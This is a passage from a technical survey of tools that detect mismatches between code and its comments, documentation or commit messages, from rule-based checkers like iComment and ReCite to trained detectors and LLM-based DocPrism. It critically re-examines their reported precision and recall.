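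Quality classifiers can also filter training data. About 56% of the messages in Tian and colleagues' sample were good, compared with about 82% of those that C-Good selected. Training on the selected messages would expose a model to more explanations, though not necessarily more accurate ones. The scores can also show differences between projects. Faragó and colleagues' checker flagged 55% of 5,000 random GitHub messages for too little context, but only 3% of messages from the Linux kernel.

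Message quality ratings are less useful for deciding which AI-written changes to trust. In Rabbi and colleagues' data, 45.6% of the messages that C-Good rated good belonged to merged pull requests, compared with 58.0% of the deficient ones. Language models can also easily produce a summary and a plausible reason. All six models in Wan and colleagues' study gave a reason in at least 92% of their messages, while the developers did so in 33.7%.

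## Checkers that turn text into rules

A program can test a sentence against code if the sentence is first translated into a rule that the code either obeys or breaks. For instance, "Add tests" becomes "the list of changed files must include a test file". The oldest inconsistency checkers work this way. They find sentences that fit a known form, translate each one into a rule, and use program analysis (software that examines other software) to check whether the code obeys it. They ignore sentences that don't fit a known form.

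### iComment: locks and calls in C

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) presented *iComment*, which they believed was the first tool to check comments in ordinary language against code. It covers comments about locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, and comments about function calls, such as a warning that a function must not run while the processor is handling an interrupt.

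One of its finds was in a disk-controller driver in Linux 2.6.11, where the comment above the function `reset_hardware` reads "Caller must hold instance lock!" The tool handles such a comment in three steps:

1. **Find the sentence.** It picks out comments on the chosen topic by keywords such as "lock", and looks for words such as "must" that signal a rule.
2. **Translate it.** Language-processing software works out the grammar: the caller does the holding, and the lock is what it holds. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions learned from comments that people labelled by hand, then decides what kind of rule this is. Program analysis helps to fill in the names.
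3. **Check the code.** It looks at the places that call `reset_hardware` and checks whether they hold the lock. The function `in2000_bus_reset` didn't, and the Linux developers confirmed and fixed the bug.

In a similar case in Mozilla, the comment was wrong. It told callers of `ConvertToSID` to hold the cache lock, but the code released that lock just before the call. A developer replied that he should have removed the comment.

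On Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache, iComment extracted 1,832 rules and found 60 real inconsistencies. Tan and colleagues judged 33 of them to be bugs and 27 to be bad comments. By publication, developers had confirmed 12 of the bugs and 7 of the bad comments. The paper's "false positive rate" of 38.8% is the share of warnings that were wrong, not the false-alarm rate defined earlier. That rate implies about 98 warnings and a precision of 61%.

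That precision seems low for a tool that translated at least 90.8% of its rules correctly in each program. But most code obeys most rules, so correctly translated rules seldom produce a warning. A mistranslated rule describes something the programmer never intended, and the code may well break it. If 5% of the 1,832 rules were wrong and the code broke 40% of those, that alone would give about 37 false warnings, close to the 38 that the paper's figures imply. (The 5% and 40% are invented, and errors in the program analysis could also have contributed.)

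### @tComment: null values in Java

In 2012 Shin Hwei Tan and three co-authors, including Lin Tan of the iComment paper, applied the approach to Java with @tComment. It deals with *null*, the value for "no object". Passing null to a method that doesn't expect it is a common cause of crashes, so programmers often note in documentation comments whether a method accepts it.

@tComment replaces the third step with a test. According to *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024), it extracts a rule about null inputs from a method's comment, then uses Randoop, a random test generator, to test whether the method breaks it. For example, a comment may state that `setName` throws an `IllegalArgumentException` if the name is null. If a test passes null and the method returns normally, the comment and the code are inconsistent.

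Xu and colleagues put @tComment's precision at 0.48, below iComment's, even though running a method shows directly what it does. One likely difficulty is that a comment such as "The name must not be null" instructs callers without specifying what happens if they pass null. A method that accepts null is arguably consistent with that comment, yet a tool that checks for an exception would report it. Later tools generate tests from free text and so aren't limited to null values.

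### Letting a language model write the rule

Recent checkers keep the third step but use a language model for the translation. *Leveraging Large Language Model to Assist Detecting Rust Code Comment Inconsistency*, by Yichi Zhang, Zixi Liu and colleagues (2024), presents RustC4, a checker for Rust. Rust programs "panic", or stop abruptly, on certain errors, and programmers use comments to warn of the conditions that cause a panic. The model extracts three kinds of constraint from these comments: the range of an integer, whether a collection may be empty, and list positions. Program analysis then looks for the same constraints in the code. The paper reports that RustC4 detected 177 of the 180 inconsistent pairs in a dataset the team built from 12 projects. Developers had confirmed and fixed 23 when the paper was submitted.

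MPChecker looks for rules that connect two or more parameters, the inputs of a function, in Python data-science libraries. Xiufeng Xu (not the Xu of DocPrism), Xie and colleagues give an example from the statistics library statsmodels in *Detecting Multi-Parameter Constraint Inconsistencies in Python Data Science Libraries* (2024), which uses the tool's earlier name, MPDetector. According to the documentation, the `AutoReg` class gives a warning in certain cases if `trend` is not "n" *and* `seasonal` is not False, but the code uses *or*. A user who changes only `trend` would expect no warning and get one.

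MPChecker uses GPT-4 to turn a sentence of documentation into a logical formula. It then analyses the code by symbolic execution, which runs a function with symbols instead of actual inputs and records the conditions that lead down each path. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, compares the formula with those conditions. On its looser setting, MPChecker warns only if the documented rule contradicts every path, while on the stricter one it warns if the rule and the code aren't equivalent.

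The model sometimes garbles a name or reverses a comparison, which would make a correct sentence look wrong. MPChecker therefore scores how closely each part of the extracted rule resembles the nearest condition in the code:

similarity = α × (match of names) + β × (match of operators) + α × (match of values), where 2α + β = 1

For names and values, the similarity score depends on how many characters differ. For operators, "<" and "<=" score 0.82, while "<" and ">" score 0.5. If the overall similarity is above 0.85, MPChecker treats the mismatch as the model's slip and discards the result. In one case GPT-4 wrote `samples` for `n_samples`, which gave 0.86. However, a programmer's small slip in the documentation could look the same, and Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) concede in *Identifying Multi-parameter Constraint Errors in Python Data Science Library API Documentation* that no definite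 rule separates the two.

In a test on 216 altered constraints, 126 of which were inconsistent with the code, MPChecker found 117 of the inconsistencies and raised two false alarms. The paper reports a precision of 92.8%, but that figure is the recall (117 out of 126). The precision is 98% (117 out of 119). The nine missed inconsistencies depended on code in other functions, which MPChecker doesn't follow because the number of possible paths would grow too large.

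GPT-4 alone, given the documentation and the code, found only 7 of the 126. That comparison may be harsh, since the paper also required a sound explanation and reports that the model often gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

In the DocPrism paper, Xu and colleagues credit both RustC4 and MPChecker with a precision above 0.95. MPChecker's figure, at least, comes from a set in which 58% of the items were inconsistent, far more than in a typical project. There is less evidence from unaltered documentation, but it is still good. Xu, Xie and colleagues reported 14 inconsistencies to library developers, who confirmed 11. For instance, according to scikit-learn's documentation of `lars_path`, the user must supply `Gram` if `X` is None, but the code raised an error when the user did so.

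### ReCite: functions that no longer exist

*We Must Have Missed This Comment* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler rule, that any function mentioned in a comment should exist. Its tool, ReCite, applies this rule to comments in the Linux kernel. Comparing a comment with the code next to it isn't enough, because the comment can become outdated when somebody renames or deletes a function in a distant file.

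The first stage searches for any name followed by a pair of brackets, such as `foo()`. In version 6.18-rc1 of the kernel, it found 83,241 mentions in comments. ReCite then looks for each name in the code outside comments and uses Coccinelle, a tool that matches patterns in C code, to check for a function of that name. It found no such function for 8,258 mentions.

Reporting all 8,258 cases would have produced many false alarms. In 7,177 of them, ReCite had found no matching function even in the version where the name first entered the comment. Sun and colleagues examined 400 of these by hand. In 38%, the name referred to something other than a function, such as `kexec()` used as a verb. Another 28% were abbreviations or patterns covering several functions, 11% named something outside the kernel, and in 6% the function existed but the tool had missed it. Only 17% named a kernel function that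 was missing, mostly because the comment's writer had mistyped the name or used one that was already out of date.

In its second stage, ReCite processes the other 1,081 mentions. It returns to the commit that introduced the name and uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to identify which function the comment refers to, because the kernel can have several functions of the same name for different processors. This leaves 999 mentions. ReCite then searches forward through the history for the commit in which the function disappeared. It uses the model to determine from that commit's message and diff whether the developer deleted the function or moved its work to a successor. If the successor is also gone, ReCite repeats the search, up to a fixed limit. It completed the history for 869 mentions, which it reports as stale references.

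For example, a comment referred readers to `ieee80211_start_scan()`, but a developer had split that function in two, and the main scanning logic is now in `__ieee80211_start_scan()`. In the third stage, the model receives the comment, the history and the current code and proposes a repair. In this case it suggested the new name, and the kernel's maintainers accepted the change.

The second stage relies on commit messages being true. One commit's title, "fold dentry_kill() into dput()", helped the model identify `dput()` as the successor to `dentry_kill()`. RefDiff, an older tool that analyses only the code, reported that `dentry_kill()` had been removed. A false commit message could presumably mislead ReCite.

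Sun and colleagues checked each stage on 200 cases. For the first and third rows of the table, they sampled cases on which tools disagreed, so those cases were harder than average.

| Question | Result on the sample |
|---|---|
| Does the function exist? | 87% right; it missed 21% of existing functions, often because C macros (text substitutions made before compiling) had generated them |
| Which function did the comment mean? | No real reference missed, 13 accepted wrongly; right file in 170 of 173 cases |
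| What replaced the function? | Found 90.5% of the successors; 73.6% of those it named were right |
| Is the repair useful? | 85 directly usable, 93 in need of editing, 22 for comments that needed no such repair |

The last row shows that 89.0% of the repairs were useful and 42.5% could be applied directly, which are the figures that matter most to a maintainer. The 22 failures were false alarms. Nine of the comments recorded past changes and so rightly mentioned old names, seven named functions that still existed, and six named something other than a function. Some repairs that needed editing replaced the name correctly but left other outdated wording. In one, the replacement function now only returns 0, so the comment about helping it should have been deleted.

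By the time of the paper, maintainers had accepted 50 of the 75 submitted patches and rejected none, with the rest pending or under discussion. Of the 50, 15 used ReCite's text unchanged, 16 used its text after people edited it, and people wrote the other 19 by hand.

Sun and colleagues report 98.9% recall for ReCite, but its recall across the whole kernel is probably closer to 40% or 50%. They measured recall on 200 flagged and 200 unflagged mentions, and two of the unflagged ones were stale. In the whole kernel, ReCite left 82,372 mentions unflagged. If 1% of those are stale, it missed about 800, roughly as many as it found. Two cases are weak evidence for that rate, but the 400 hand-checked mentions also suggest that ReCite missed many. Of these, 65 were typos or names that were out of date from the start, which suggests about 1,170 among the 7,177 mentions that ReCite set aside. A trained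 detector that Sun and colleagues also tried flagged 84% of the 400 mentions in the balanced sample.

A stale reference can also be a sign of a fault in the code. One comment explained an early exit by referring to `hw_perf_group_sched_in()`, a function deleted in 2010. After that, the condition for the exit could never be true, so the line beneath the comment had been dead code for about 15 years. Sun and colleagues submitted a patch to remove the comment and the dead line.

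### Rules for change descriptions

None of these tools checks commit messages or pull-request text, but a program can also test some of the claims in them, and the diff supplies most of the facts needed. The rules below are a sketch, and nobody has measured their precision.

| Claim | Rule | Where the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Names a changed file | The file is in the list of changed files | The author mentions the file only as background |
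| Names a changed function or constant | The name is on a changed line, or the changed line is inside that function | The author shortens the name, or the diff doesn't show which function the line belongs to |
| "Add X" or "remove X" | X is on more plus lines than minus lines, or the reverse | X is an idea and not a name in the code |
| "Add tests" | The changed files include a test file | The project keeps tests in the same file as the code |
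| "Update X from 1.2 to 1.3" | A minus line for X has the old number and a plus line has the new one | The project computes its version number |

The message of the upload commit, "Retry failed uploads up to 5 times and add tests", names no file, function or version, so most of the rules have nothing to test. The rule for tests does apply, and the checker correctly warns that the commit has no test file. It misses the other two inconsistencies. It doesn't detect the wrong retry limit (the code has 3) because no rule covers "up to 5 times", and it doesn't detect the removed timeout because every rule starts from something in the message, which doesn't mention the timeout.

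Suppose the message had been more precise: "In `upload.py`, change `MAX_RETRIES` from 1 to 5 and add tests". It would pass the rules for files and constants, but it would fail the last rule, if that rule were extended from versions to other values, because the code sets the constant to 3 instead of 5. These rules therefore test precise descriptions most thoroughly, and an author can avoid them by being vague.

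Some rules could work in the other direction, starting from the diff. A project might require the description to name every new outside package, which would have drawn attention to the one in the event-stream commit. But somebody has to choose in advance which omissions matter, and a rule for new packages wouldn't detect a missing timeout.

Experience with ReCite also suggests that checkers should treat names carefully. A message such as "Fix the crash in `parse()`" may be true even if the developer made the fix in another function that `parse()` calls. The rule for named functions should therefore apply only when the message says that the function itself changed, which again requires understanding the sentence. Passing a rule is also weak evidence that a message is accurate, since a commit that adds an empty test file satisfies "add tests".

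### Why precision and narrow coverage go together

A warning is correct only if the checker interprets the sentence correctly and the program analysis correctly determines the relevant fact. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to accept only sentences that have one likely meaning and concern facts that a program can establish. Supporting each additional kind of sentence adds chances to misinterpret the text or the code.

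If ReCite had reported all 8,258 names without a matching function, only about a quarter of the warnings would have been correct, judging by the hand-checked samples. Requiring a traceable history raised precision to 89%, but by the same estimate it also discarded more than half of the real errors.

The narrow forms of text that these checkers handle are also rare. Tan and colleagues extracted 1,832 rules from four programs, two of which, Linux and Mozilla, together had about 1.5 million lines of comments. That is fewer than one rule for every 800 lines. MPChecker's authors had to check about 1,500 commits by hand in each of four libraries to build a dataset of 72 constraints.

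Language models make the translation more flexible, but the third step still needs a rule that a program can check. No such rule captures "make uploads more reliable" or "clean up the retry logic". *Detecting Code-Comment Inconsistencies in Smart Contracts by Combining LLM and Program Analysis* describes existing checkers as typically limited to fixed types of inconsistency. If a tenth of the false claims in a project's commit messages took one of the forms in the table, even a perfect rule checker would find only that tenth. When such a checker gives no warning, the description may be accurate, or it may contain nothing that the checker can turn into a rule.

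## Detectors trained on revision history

Unlike a rule checker, a trained classifier accepts any comment and any code. It learns from labelled examples, but it needs tens of thousands of them, and labelling that many by hand would take years. Panthaplackel and colleagues took their labels from project histories instead. The later detectors described here learned from the same data or a cleaned version of it.

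### Labels from consecutive commits

Panthaplackel and colleagues compared consecutive commits in Java projects and looked for changed methods. Each case gave them two versions of a comment and its method, (C₁, M₁) and (C₂, M₂). They paired the old comment C₁ with the new code M₂ and chose the label by what the developer had done to the comment:

- If the developer changed the comment too (C₁ ≠ C₂), the pair is inconsistent.
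- If the developer left the comment alone (C₁ = C₂), the pair is consistent.

The reasoning is that a developer who edits a comment along with the code probably does so because the code change made the comment wrong, and that a developer who leaves the comment alone did not need to edit it.

One inconsistent pair comes from the method `lookupField` in Apache Calcite Avatica. Its comment described it as looking up a field by name and returning the field's ordinal, meaning its position in a list. A developer changed the method to return the field itself, which made the old comment false. The procedure correctly labels the old comment and the new code inconsistent.

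*Code Comment Inconsistency Detection and Rectification Using a Large Language Model*, by Rong, Yu and colleagues, includes a consistent pair from the dataset. The comment describes a method that derives a "sample format" by combining information from two other formats. A developer deleted two lines that adjusted the width and height, and passed on the original values instead. The method still combines the two formats, so the comment, which the developer left unchanged, is still true and the "consistent" label is again correct.

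The dataset covers three kinds of comment: the summary (the first sentence of a method's documentation), `@param` comments on a method's inputs, and `@return` comments on its result. Panthaplackel and colleagues kept only changes likely to matter to the comment. For example, they kept a `@param` comment only if the developer had changed the name or type of an input. This left 21,218 inconsistent pairs and 161,483 consistent ones. They discarded most of the consistent pairs to make the two groups equal, which gave 40,688 examples from 1,518 projects. The training and test examples come from different projects.

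This method works only for text that developers revise. A commit message normally stays as its author first wrote it, so a project's history contains no corrected version to compare it with.

### How the labels go wrong

Developers also edit comments that are true. One comment in the dataset read "Parses the given JSON and returns ether a JSONObject or a JSONArry". A developer corrected the two misspellings in a commit that also changed the method, so the procedure labelled the old comment inconsistent. Panthaplackel and colleagues had a filter for spelling corrections, but it missed this one. Rong and colleagues use it as an example of their training data, with "inconsistent" as the expected answer.

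The opposite error happens when a developer forgets to update the comment. Suppose the Calcite developer had changed `lookupField` without touching its comment. Then C₁ = C₂, and the procedure would label the pair consistent. A detector trained on such pairs would learn to accept the outdated comments it should catch. Panthaplackel and colleagues tried to limit these cases by using only popular projects, which they expected to be well maintained.

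To measure the noise, one of them checked a random sample of the test set by hand and removed 11% of the examples for having the wrong label, 6% for being poor examples (such as a comment that read "document me") and 3% because the right label was unclear. In total, 26–28% of the pairs labelled inconsistent and 8–12% of those labelled consistent were removed. Xu and colleagues cite these totals as the rates of wrong labels, but the totals include the poor examples, so the rates of plainly wrong labels must be lower.

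Zhong and colleagues found more errors with a stricter definition. The 600 comments they judged were all labeled "inconsistent" in this dataset, but 274 (45.7%) did not contradict the new code. In 219 of those cases, the developer had only added or removed information. Summaries were the worst group, with 111 wrong labels out of 200.

### The first model

Panthaplackel and colleagues' just-in-time model receives the old comment and a tagged version of the diff. In the Alluxio change described earlier, for example, the tags mark that the developer replaced `String` with `PropertyKey`, inserted `.toString()` and kept everything else. The model then works in four steps:

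1. A neural network reads the comment in both directions and turns each word into a list of numbers.
2. A second network does the same for the tagged code. One variant reads the code as a sequence, another reads its syntax tree (a diagram of its grammatical structure), and a hybrid does both.
3. An attention mechanism relates each word of the comment to the parts of the code that matter most for it. It could learn to connect "ordinal" with a changed return value, for instance.
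4. The model combines the results into a single list of numbers and calculates the probability that the comment is inconsistent.

The post hoc model has the same design but receives only the new code. The table gives results on 300 examples that remained after the hand check. Half of them are inconsistent, so random guessing would have an accuracy of 50%.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
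|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model, post hoc | 53.7% | 77.3% | 55.2% |
| Simple rule: flag the comment if it shares a word with deleted code | 77.7% | 72.0% | 75.7% |
| Hybrid model, just-in-time | 87.1% | 79.6% | 83.8% |
| The same, with hand-designed features | 92.3% | 82.4% | 87.8% |

Without the diff, the hybrid model did little better than guessing. Even the simple rule beat it by a wide margin, because the rule uses the diff. The hand-designed features in the last row include grammatical information and whether a word appears in both the comment and the code.

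For `@param` comments, Panthaplackel and colleagues also tried an older rule that flags any comment that doesn't begin with the name of one of the method's inputs. It reached an F1 of 93.8% on the hand-checked examples, close to the best trained models, so many of these inconsistencies are probably renamed inputs. Inconsistent summaries are harder to detect, and the hybrid model with added features found only 57.0% of the summaries labelled inconsistent in the full test set.

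### Three later detectors

Rong and colleagues built the detector **C4RLLaMA** by further training CodeLLaMA, an openly available language model for code, on the Panthaplackel dataset, with every example rewritten as a question and an answer. In the post hoc setting, the question is whether the code is consistent with the comment. In the just-in-time setting, the model is given the tagged diff, and the question is whether the changes caused a problem. If the answer is "inconsistent", the model also writes a corrected comment. In a manual check, 65.0% of its corrections were right in the just-in-time setting and 55.9% in the post hoc setting.

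**CCISolver** came with a cleaned version of the dataset, CCIBench. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates, then used rules to discard trivial edits such as corrected typos. They kept a remaining inconsistency only if at least two of three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) agreed that the comment was wrong. CCIBench has 22,360 examples, a little over half the original number. Apart from removing duplicates, all these steps target wrong "inconsistent" labels, so a comment that a developer forgot to update can still be labeled "consistent".

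CCISolver uses a small model to detect inconsistencies and a large one to write corrections. The small model encodes the comment, the code and the diff. After each round of training, GPT-4o writes new examples similar to a sample of those the detector got wrong, and the detector also trains on these. The detector's F1 on CCIBench is 89.54%.

*Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2025) introduces **CARL-CCI**. Earlier detectors take the diff as one mixed sequence of old and new code. CARL-CCI also takes the old code and the new code as separate lists. For `lookupField`, the first list would contain `return i` and the second `return field`, which should make it easier to detect that the word "ordinal" fits only the old code. A second training objective moves the encodings of a comment and its diff closer together if the two are consistent and further apart if they are not.

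Removing the separate lists and edit labels lowers F1 on CCIBench from 93.38% to 90.23%, whereas removing the second training objective lowers it only to 93.06%. The model has about 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), yet it beat three code models with roughly 7 billion parameters that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the same data.

This table gives just-in-time F1 on the two full test sets:

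| Detector | Panthaplackel dataset | CCIBench |
|---|---|---|
| Panthaplackel and colleagues | 81.96% | 87.15% |
| C4RLLaMA | 85.24% | 88.67% |
| CCISolver | 86.19% | 89.54% |
| CARL-CCI | 90.89% | 93.38% |

The steady improvement in the first column is hard to interpret because the labels are noisy. Suppose 100 comments are labeled "inconsistent" but, as Zhong and colleagues' count suggests, only 54 contradict the code. A perfect detector would flag only those 54 and get a recall of 54%. C4RLLaMA and CCISolver have a recall of about 85%, so they must also flag at least 30 of the other 46. By this estimate, they have partly learned to predict whether a developer will edit a comment rather than whether the comment is false.

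### C4RLLaMA on natural pairs

All these scores come from test examples produced by Panthaplackel and colleagues' procedure. The old comment and new code in each inconsistent pair never appeared together in a committed version of a project, because the developer replaced the comment in the same commit that introduced the code. Xu and colleagues therefore tested C4RLLaMA on naturally occurring pairs.

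They trained the model with Rong and colleagues' scripts and checked that it reproduced the published results on the Panthaplackel dataset. The scores differed by 2.7% on average. They then ran the model on 500 documented functions from five popular Java projects, using each function and its documentation as they stood in the code.

C4RLLaMA flagged all 500. Xu and colleagues suspected that the format might be the cause, since the model had trained on single summaries, `@param` comments and `@return` comments, not on whole blocks of documentation. When they split the documentation into 1,159 such parts and ran the model again, it flagged 1,158.

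To measure precision, they had two people judge the model's output for 50 randomly chosen functions, both for the full documentation and for each part. Because C4RLLaMA doesn't explain its warnings, the judges looked at its corrected comments. They counted a warning as right if the model had changed at least one inconsistent passage, even if the new wording was also wrong. Precision was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.14.

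A detector that flags everything has a precision equal to the base rate, so a figure of this size is unsurprising. Xu and colleagues confirmed inconsistencies in 53 of the 500 functions (10.6%) by checking DocPrism's warnings, but DocPrism may have missed others.

The published precision for C4RLLaMA was 0.94, but Rong and colleagues had compared its verdicts with the dataset's labels, while Xu and colleagues used human judges. The new scoring method could therefore have caused some of the drop. To find out, Xu and colleagues applied the same method to a sample of 50 summaries from the Panthaplackel dataset that either C4RLLaMA or DocPrism had flagged:

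| How they scored C4RLLaMA | Panthaplackel dataset | Natural Java pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Against the dataset's labels | 0.89 | No labels exist |
| By human judges | 0.83 (0.67–0.92) | 0.08 (0.05–0.14) |

Changing the scoring method made little difference on the old data, so the change of data must have caused the fall from 0.83 to 0.08.

The 0.83 may be too high. Zhong and colleagues judged that only 89 of 200 summaries labelled inconsistent really were. C4RLLaMA flagged 86% of the summaries labelled inconsistent, so it could not have reached 0.83 by their standard. But Xu and colleagues used the same criteria for both datasets, so lenient criteria would have raised both figures.

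It is less clear what made the new data so different. The dataset's inconsistent pairs are artificial, as Xu and colleagues point out, but that can't be the full explanation because its consistent pairs are natural. They contain comments that developers left unchanged when they revised the code. C4RLLaMA's scores on the dataset imply that it passed about 89% of these consistent pairs, yet it passed none of the 500 Java functions. Perhaps it relied on some incidental feature of the dataset, such as the text's formatting or the fact that every method had just changed. Xu and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately.

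### C4RLLaMA on kernel comments

Sun and colleagues compared ReCite with C4RLLaMA, a trained detector. C4RLLaMA flagged 84% of their 400 mentions of functions in kernel comments, but only 180 (45%) were out of date.

C4RLLaMA flagged 152 of the 180 outdated mentions, a recall of 84.4%, but it also flagged 183 of the 220 others, a false-alarm rate of 83.2%. Its precision was 45.4%, and 45% of all the mentions were outdated, so its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether a mention was out of date. On the 200 mentions that ReCite did not flag, nearly all of which were up to date, its precision was 1.2%.

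This test is much harsher than the one on Java code. The kernel is written in C, and C4RLLaMA was trained on Java. In about 60% of the cases that ReCite traced, the function was in a different file from the comment, so the code beside the comment gave C4RLLaMA little useful information. The result does not show how well C4RLLaMA would do on the task it was designed for. But a detector that lacks the necessary information could also accept most comments, and when a second research team tested C4RLLaMA, it again flagged most of them.

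### Would the diff have helped?

Xu and colleagues tested C4RLLaMA only in the post hoc setting, so their results may not be a good guide to its just-in-time performance. Panthaplackel and colleagues' findings support this view, since adding the diff raised the hybrid model's accuracy from 55.2% to 83.8%.

The dataset is also more realistic for just-in-time use. When a developer has edited a method but not yet its comment, a detector running in the code editor would receive the old comment and the new code, the same kind of input as in the tests.

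However, the missing diff did not cause the fall in precision. C4RLLaMA had no diff in either of Xu and colleagues' tests, and its precision still reached 0.83 on the historical data. There is also little sign that this detector depends on the diff. Its F1 on the Panthaplackel dataset was 88% in Xu and colleagues' post hoc run, without the diff, and 85.24% in Nguyen and colleagues' just-in-time comparison, with it. These were separate training runs, so the small difference means little.

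A more serious problem is that the just-in-time scores do not measure how well a detector gives the most useful warnings. A warning at commit time helps only if the developer has forgotten to update the comment, but in every example labelled inconsistent, the developer remembered. The forgotten comments are among the examples labelled consistent, so when a detector correctly flags one, the warning is counted as a false alarm. The 300 hand-checked examples don't solve this, because Panthaplackel and colleagues removed mislabelled examples instead of correcting the labels. Any forgotten comments they recognised are therefore missing from that test.

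Comments that developers forget to update may also be harder to detect than those they remember to update. A developer who renames a parameter will often see the old name in the comment just above, but may not notice that a change deep inside the method has made the summary false. If so, the published recall is too high for the forgotten comments, which are the ones a detector needs to find.

A fairer test would run a just-in-time detector on real commits in which the developer changed a method but not its comment. The detector would receive the diff, every pair would be natural, and a correct warning would point to a comment that somebody had forgotten to update. People would judge the warnings, so measuring precision would require no labels in advance. Xu and colleagues' result doesn't prove that these detectors fail in just-in-time use, but until someone runs such a test, an F1 above 90%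 on historical pairs is weak evidence that they work.

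## Language models asked to compare text with code

A developer can ask a general-purpose language model whether a function and its documentation agree, without writing rules or collecting thousands of labelled examples. The model gives an answer and an explanation for any kind of claim in the documentation, but in practice these models report an inconsistency almost every time.

While building DocPrism, Xu and colleagues gave Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 70B model 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular open-source projects. Their simplest prompt asked it to identify any inconsistencies between the code and the documentation. Across four ordinary prompts and four programming languages, it flagged 90–97% of the functions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 flagged 82–91%, even though its prompt told it not to report undocumented details.

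Those details are a large part of the problem, because a model asked to find mismatches can nearly always point to a line of code that the text leaves out. Xu and colleagues also tried the prompts on their fully labelled set of 52 Python functions. With the simplest prompt, 72% of the mismatches Llama reported were under-promises. It flagged 49 of the 52 functions, including all six that were inconsistent, for 100% recall and 12% precision.

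### How DocPrism works

DocPrism uses the same model but gives it a form with eight fields, which it fills in from top to bottom. An ordinary program then handles the result:

1. The model summarises the documentation in the first field and the code in the second.
2. It answers a yes-or-no question about over-promises. If there are any, it lists and explains them in the next field.
3. It does the same for direct mismatches. The question here is whether the code correctly implements what the documentation mentions.
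4. It does the same for under-promises. The question is whether the documentation fails to mention some of the code.
5. The program deletes everything from step 4 and displays the rest on a web page, with the conflicting passages highlighted.

In the Hoppscotch function from earlier, for example, DocPrism reported that the code doesn't add the 1 described in the comment. The function also returns 0 when a team has no collections, which the comment doesn't mention. If the model detected this omission, it could report it in the last field, and the program would delete that report.

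The model therefore doesn't have to leave anything out. Xu and colleagues argue that it also doesn't have to remember the definitions of three kinds of inconsistency while it writes, because each question comes directly before its answer. The questions need careful wording, though. The one about direct mismatches is vague enough to also cover over-promises, and DocPrism sometimes lists the same problem under both.

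A bigger drawback is that DocPrism deletes every under-promise, including the serious ones. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It covers tools that AI agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. An agent chooses a tool by its description and can't see the code, so the paper's checker, DCIChecker, reports undeclared functions and three kinds of undeclared side effect: heavy resource use, lasting system changes and data leaks. One example is a tool described as searching local files by name that also uploads the user's query to a remote server. DocPrism's model might well detect the upload, but it would probably put it in the field that the program deletes.

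### Why an instruction was not enough

A simpler approach is to tell the model not to report under-promises. Xu and colleagues tried this in an ablation, a test that compares a tool with versions that lack some of its parts. The table shows the results on the 52 labelled functions, with counts calculated from the published rates. Each row modifies the version in the row above.

| Version | Functions flagged | Rightly flagged (of 6) | Precision | Under-promises among the reports |
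|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for any inconsistencies | 49 | 6 | 0.12 | 72% |
| Also ask for the conflicting passages and an explanation | 49 | 6 | 0.12 | 44% |
| Also define the three kinds and forbid under-promises | 51 | 6 | 0.12 | 28% |
| Have the model label each finding instead, and let a program delete the under-promises | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 27% |
| Also ask for summaries first | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 50% |
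| DocPrism: separate questions instead of labels | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0% |

The instruction in the third row reduced the share of under-promises, but the model still reported an inconsistency in nearly every function. Only 10% of its individual reports were right, 28% were under-promises, and about 62% were wrong for other reasons, so undocumented details explain only part of the false reports. The form of the request may explain some of the rest. It is easier to answer that there are no inconsistencies when a prompt asks a yes-or-no question than when it asks for a list, which implies that some exist. The ablation doesn't separate this effect from the other effects of DocPrism's questions.

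Having the model label each flag and a program filter the flags by label halved the number of flags. However, the model labelled some under-promises, where the description claims less than the code does, as direct mismatches, so the program didn't delete them. The model classified under-promises correctly much more often when asked separate questions.

It is unclear whether the summaries help. Adding them to the version with labels reduced the number of correct flags from five to two, and Xu and colleagues didn't test DocPrism without them. Jin and Chen (2025) found some support for using summaries in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*. They asked models whether correct solutions to programming exercises met their descriptions. On HumanEval, a standard set of exercises, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the solutions when asked directly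 and 85.4% when it summarised the description and the code separately before comparing them. But the test contained only correct code, so the summaries may have just made the model more lenient. That would also fit the loss of three correct flags in the ablation.

The ablation is weak evidence for DocPrism's precision because it used only 52 functions. The precision of 0.71 comes from five correct flags out of seven, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.92. The paper also reports a recall of 0.71, but its F1 of 0.77 and accuracy of 0.94 imply that DocPrism found five of the six inconsistent functions, a recall of 0.83. The evidence for the drop in the flag rate is much stronger, because the drop recurred on the 1,991 functions, where the version with labels and summaries flagged 52–60% of the functions in each language and DocPrism flagged 14–19%.

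### Results on functions as developers left them

DocPrism flagged 337 of the 1,991 functions, and 211 of those flags were right:

| Language | Functions | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 500 | 93 | 61 | 0.66 |
| TypeScript | 494 | 81 | 57 | 0.70 |
| C++ | 497 | 71 | 40 | 0.56 |
| Java | 500 | 92 | 53 | 0.58 |
| All | 1,991 | 337 | 211 | 0.63 |

More than a third of DocPrism's flags were false alarms, but its precision was still far higher than the 0.08 that the trained detector C4RLLaMA reached on the Java functions. A flag counts as right if at least one of its reports is correct, so a developer would also see some wrong reports about functions that DocPrism flagged rightly. Of the 608 individual reports, 352 (58%) were correct.

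In 47% of the correct reports, the code conflicted with the behaviour that the documentation described, and in another 30% a documented feature was missing. The rest mostly concerned wrong parameters, types or names. A rule checker could find many of these smaller errors, but few of the conflicts in behaviour fit a fixed pattern.

Recall on this set is unknown because Xu and colleagues labelled only the functions that DocPrism flagged. Labelling the other 1,654, at 5 to 15 minutes each, would have taken roughly another 140 to 410 hours. The available evidence on recall is five out of six in the ablation and 0.59 on the Panthaplackel dataset, where many of the labels are wrong.

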